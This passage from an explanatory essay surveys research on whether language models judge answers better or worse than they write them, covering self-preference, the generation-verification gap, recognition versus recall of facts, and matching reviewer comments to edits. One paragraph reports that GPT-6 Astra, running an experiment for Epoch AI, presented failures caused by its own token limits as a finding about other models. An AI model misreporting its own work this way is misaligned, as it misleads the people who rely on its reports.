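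Models seem to have particular trouble catching their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether six models, when judging wrong answers to questions about medical images, accepted their own more often than those of other models. After allowing for some models being lenient judges and some making more convincing mistakes, all six were more likely to accept their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

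A model may miss its own wrong answer, likely because the misreading that produced the answer also makes it look right on a second look. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes several other explanations for why models prefer their own writing: a model's output may be better, it may be more familiar to the model, or the model may write in a style it rates highly. In the last case, the model would also rate other people's work in that style highly.

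Current models can misjudge their own work too. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities rather than as a flaw in its own setup. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, some of them newer, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but this result concerns the quality of the models' work rather than how well they judge it.

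Whether a model favors its own writing may depend on how clear the standard is. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on revisions that a program could check. A model wrote a draft that broke one of its instructions, then accepted or rejected an edit that the program had confirmed would fix the problem. They found little or no sign that models resisted valid corrections because the draft was their own. This result may not extend to most comments on papers, because no program can check, for example, whether a dataset is realistic enough to satisfy a reviewer.

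A bias toward its own writing might explain some of GPT-4's misses in ARIES, if it tended to overlook correct edits that differed from what it would have written. The bias can't directly explain the false matches, because people wrote all the edits.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The opposite finding comes largely from research on self-improvement, in which a model writes several answers to each question, scores them itself and then trains on the ones it scored highest. This only works if the scores tell good answers from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from the selection:

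gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers and *g* is the model that scores them. In self-improvement, they are the same model. J is the average quality of the answers, and u_g is the score *g* gives an answer. The function *w* turns this score into a weight, for example 1 for answers above a cutoff and 0 for the rest. With such a cutoff, the formula subtracts the average quality of all the answers from the average quality of those the model kept.

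A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point this way. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap by dividing the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible, then averaging the results.

Suppose three models each write ten answers to a question and then decide which of their own answers to accept.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
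|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Right answers it accepts | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy of its judgements | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 60% | 86% | 40% |
| Gap | +20 points | +6 points | 0 |
| Relative gap | 33% | 29% | 0% |

Model B writes correct answers 80% of the time but judges answers correctly only 70% of the time, so in the ordinary sense it generates better than it verifies. Its gap is still positive because using its judgements to select answers improves accuracy. Model C judges more accurately (50%) than it writes (40%), but its judgements are useless for selection because it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

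In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right and the model accepts a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, then

accuracy after selection = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

This is higher than *p* whenever *a* is higher than *b*. A positive gap therefore means only that a model accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. GPT-4 met the equivalent condition in ARIES, where it accepted 30% of the true matches and 1.6% of the other pairs, but it was still a poor matcher. Much of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of research disappears once we separate judging well enough to be useful from judging better than one writes, or judging as well as a person does.

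Some models failed to meet even this weak condition. Song and colleagues had open models write 128 answers to each question and score each answer once. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the scoring methods. Under the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training.

Their Sudoku results are more surprising, since Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is easy to check. They used 288 small puzzles on a four-by-four grid and reported these results for the Qwen-2 models:

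| Model size in parameters | Answers right before selection | Change from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

On Sudoku, the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by choosing among its own answers, while the others gained nothing. The researchers suggest that checking a grid takes some reasoning and planning, and that the training data probably contained far fewer checked Sudoku grids than checked mathematics problems. A problem that is easy to check in principle can still be hard for a particular model to check. This also matters for matching comments to edits, because worked examples of that must be rarer than worked arithmetic.

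When one model scored another's answers, stronger judges produced larger gaps and stronger writers produced smaller ones. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to strong writers' errors being harder to detect, which agrees with the research on self-correction. Self-improvement stopped helping after two or three rounds, as the answers became less varied. On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero for models of every size, even though the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly.

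### Facts that models recognise before they can recall them

Davidson and colleagues studied how models learn facts like these. They trained eight open models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease". The training text stated each fact in ten different wordings but included no questions about it. After each pass through this text, the researchers tested how well the models could supply and recognise each fact.

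Every model could reliably tell whether Hoibalbali was the cure at a point in training when it could still rarely name it. This gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to supply the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Larger models and models trained longer on the original facts retained more.

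In the last experiment, the researchers changed an answer and trained the models on statements of the new one. The models learned to give the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that none of the new statements identified the old answer as wrong. News reports usually omit such corrections too. For example, a report that someone has become prime minister may not mention that someone else no longer is.

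This mistake resembles GPT-4's tendency to match comments to text that the authors had deleted, but the two probably have different causes. GPT-4 had both versions of the text in its prompt, with marks to show which was which, whereas these models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Public models show similar patterns. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people each propose a score and one of them is right, we can estimate how often it would support only that person:

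0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

In about 2% of cases, it would support only the person who was wrong. In the rest, it would accept both scores or neither. The models also had some trouble with outdated facts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not close the gap, which was wider in smaller versions of the models. Those versions kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones.

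How often a fact appears in the training data seems to determine whether there is a gap between a model's ability to supply it and its ability to recognise it. Models could neither supply nor recognise facts that few people write about, such as old lottery numbers, but they could do both for share prices from recent years. The gap appeared for facts that come up moderately often.

Davidson and colleagues think this may explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia, since models that have seen the facts often enough can both produce and recognise them. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. The source of the wrong answers may also matter. Song and colleagues' models had to reject wrong answers they had just written, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. The results of *Verification Mirage* suggest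 that models are worse at rejecting their own errors.

### Where matching comments to edits belongs

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three classes of gap in which models verify better than they generate. Judging might be easier for a different reason in each class, but none of these reasons applies well to matching revisions to feedback.

| Class of gap | Why judging may be easier | In matching comments to edits |
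|---|---|---|
| Factual | It takes less exposure to recognise a fact than to supply it | The model has usually never seen the revision, so it has nothing to recognise |
| Computational | A quick procedure can test a finished answer | Few comments on papers come with such a procedure |
| Aesthetic | A judge can recognise quality without being able to produce it | A beautifully written edit may have nothing to do with the comment |

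Matching revisions to feedback is closest to the aesthetic class, because both lack an objective test. But two critics can disagree about a poem without either being wrong, whereas there is a fact about why an author changed a paragraph, even though the text doesn't fully show it.

Unlike a Sudoku puzzle, a reviewer's comment has no fixed rules for checking an answer, so a model judging a revision has to infer what would satisfy the reviewer. For example, it has to decide whether the reviewer who objected to the synthetic dataset would accept real records from a single hospital. A model writing a revision also has to interpret the comment, but it can choose one reading and produce the most typical response to it. The judging model has to assess whatever the author decided to do, including responses it would never have produced.

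Matching also requires an inference about the authors' purpose. Suppose ten edits in a revised paper would help resolve a reviewer's comment, but the authors made four of them for other reasons. A perfect judge of whether edits help resolve the comment would accept all ten, so its precision at matching would be only 60%. It could avoid the four errors only with clues about the authors' reasons, such as their replies or the other reviewers' comments, because its verification is already perfect.

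So there was never much reason to expect matching to be easier than writing. This explains part of the puzzle, but not why the human expert, who faced the same vague requests and hidden purposes, did so much better than GPT-4. *The Generative AI Paradox* is more relevant to that difference, because its hypothesis is about how far models fall behind people.

Code comes closer to the computational class, because running a program can settle some questions. Even so, *CodeReviewQA* found generating ahead of verifying in some results and behind it in others. *AutoSupervision* avoids the problem of the author's purpose by asking whether a concern is resolved, but a model still has to infer what would resolve it. Davidson and colleagues regard it as an open question when and why models are better at generating than verifying, or the reverse. Their classes of tasks help to separate these cases but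 don't explain how a model could come to write well and judge badly.

### Learning to continue a text

One explanation is that models learn to write by continuing text. During initial training, a model receives a penalty for each token:

penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the training text contains a complaint about a synthetic dataset followed by a response, the model reduces its loss by learning what such responses usually look like. It can learn that a sentence about hospital records often follows this kind of complaint. It never has to state whether the sentence answers the complaint, or compare it with one that doesn't.

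*The Generative AI Paradox* hypothesizes that training rewards understanding only where it helps to reproduce the text, whereas people also learn in other ways. The paper adds that a model learns from a vast number of authors, so its output may follow what is typical of a kind of document and put style ahead of the details that a judge needs. The model may also have seen so many solutions that it can reuse one where a person would have to work the problem out.

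This would explain much about GPT-4's edits in ARIES, which were fluent and on topic, often repeated the reviewer's words and sometimes included results that GPT-4 had no access to. We would expect such edits from a model that produces likely responses.

But the results on invented facts in Davidson and colleagues' study don't fit this account well. The models in that study also learned the facts by continuing text, and the researchers never trained them to judge whether statements about the facts were true, yet they learned to judge the facts before they learned to produce them. Training on continuation therefore can't be enough to make judging the weaker ability. The models had already learned to answer questions in earlier training, which may have helped, but so had GPT-4.

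Song and colleagues found that, with reliable scoring methods, models with more pretraining gained relatively more from judging their own answers. This is another difficulty for the idea that pretraining teaches writing at the expense of judgement, since we would then expect the opposite.

The account also describes current models less well than older ones. Text on the web includes book reviews, corrected homework and arguments over code, so even a model that only continues text gets practice writing judgements. Developers then train models further to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reach correct answers. The account most convincingly explains why good writing doesn't guarantee good judgement, but not why judgement should be worse than writing or why the result varies so much from task to task.

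There is also a sense in which a model that has learned to write revisions has already learned something about matching them. We could measure how much a comment raises the probability of a particular edit:

match score = log(probability of the edit given the paper and the comment) − log(probability of the edit given the paper alone)

For example, the comment about the synthetic dataset might make the new experiment on hospital records twenty times as likely but not change the probability of an unrelated grammar correction. Without subtracting the second term, short or predictable edits would score highly whatever the comment was. The score would still miss unusual answers if the model assigned them a low probability as responses to the comment, and it could still favor edits that share the comment's wording.

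None of the matchers in ARIES worked this way. Researchers could test the idea by comparing one model's match scores with its yes-or-no answers on the same pairs. If the match scores were much more accurate, the model would have learned the connection between comments and edits, but its yes-or-no answers would not reflect it. If they were no better, the model's ability to write a plausible answer would probably involve little knowledge of which real edits answer the comment. The test requires access to the probability a model assigns to any given text, so researchers would probably have to use an open model.
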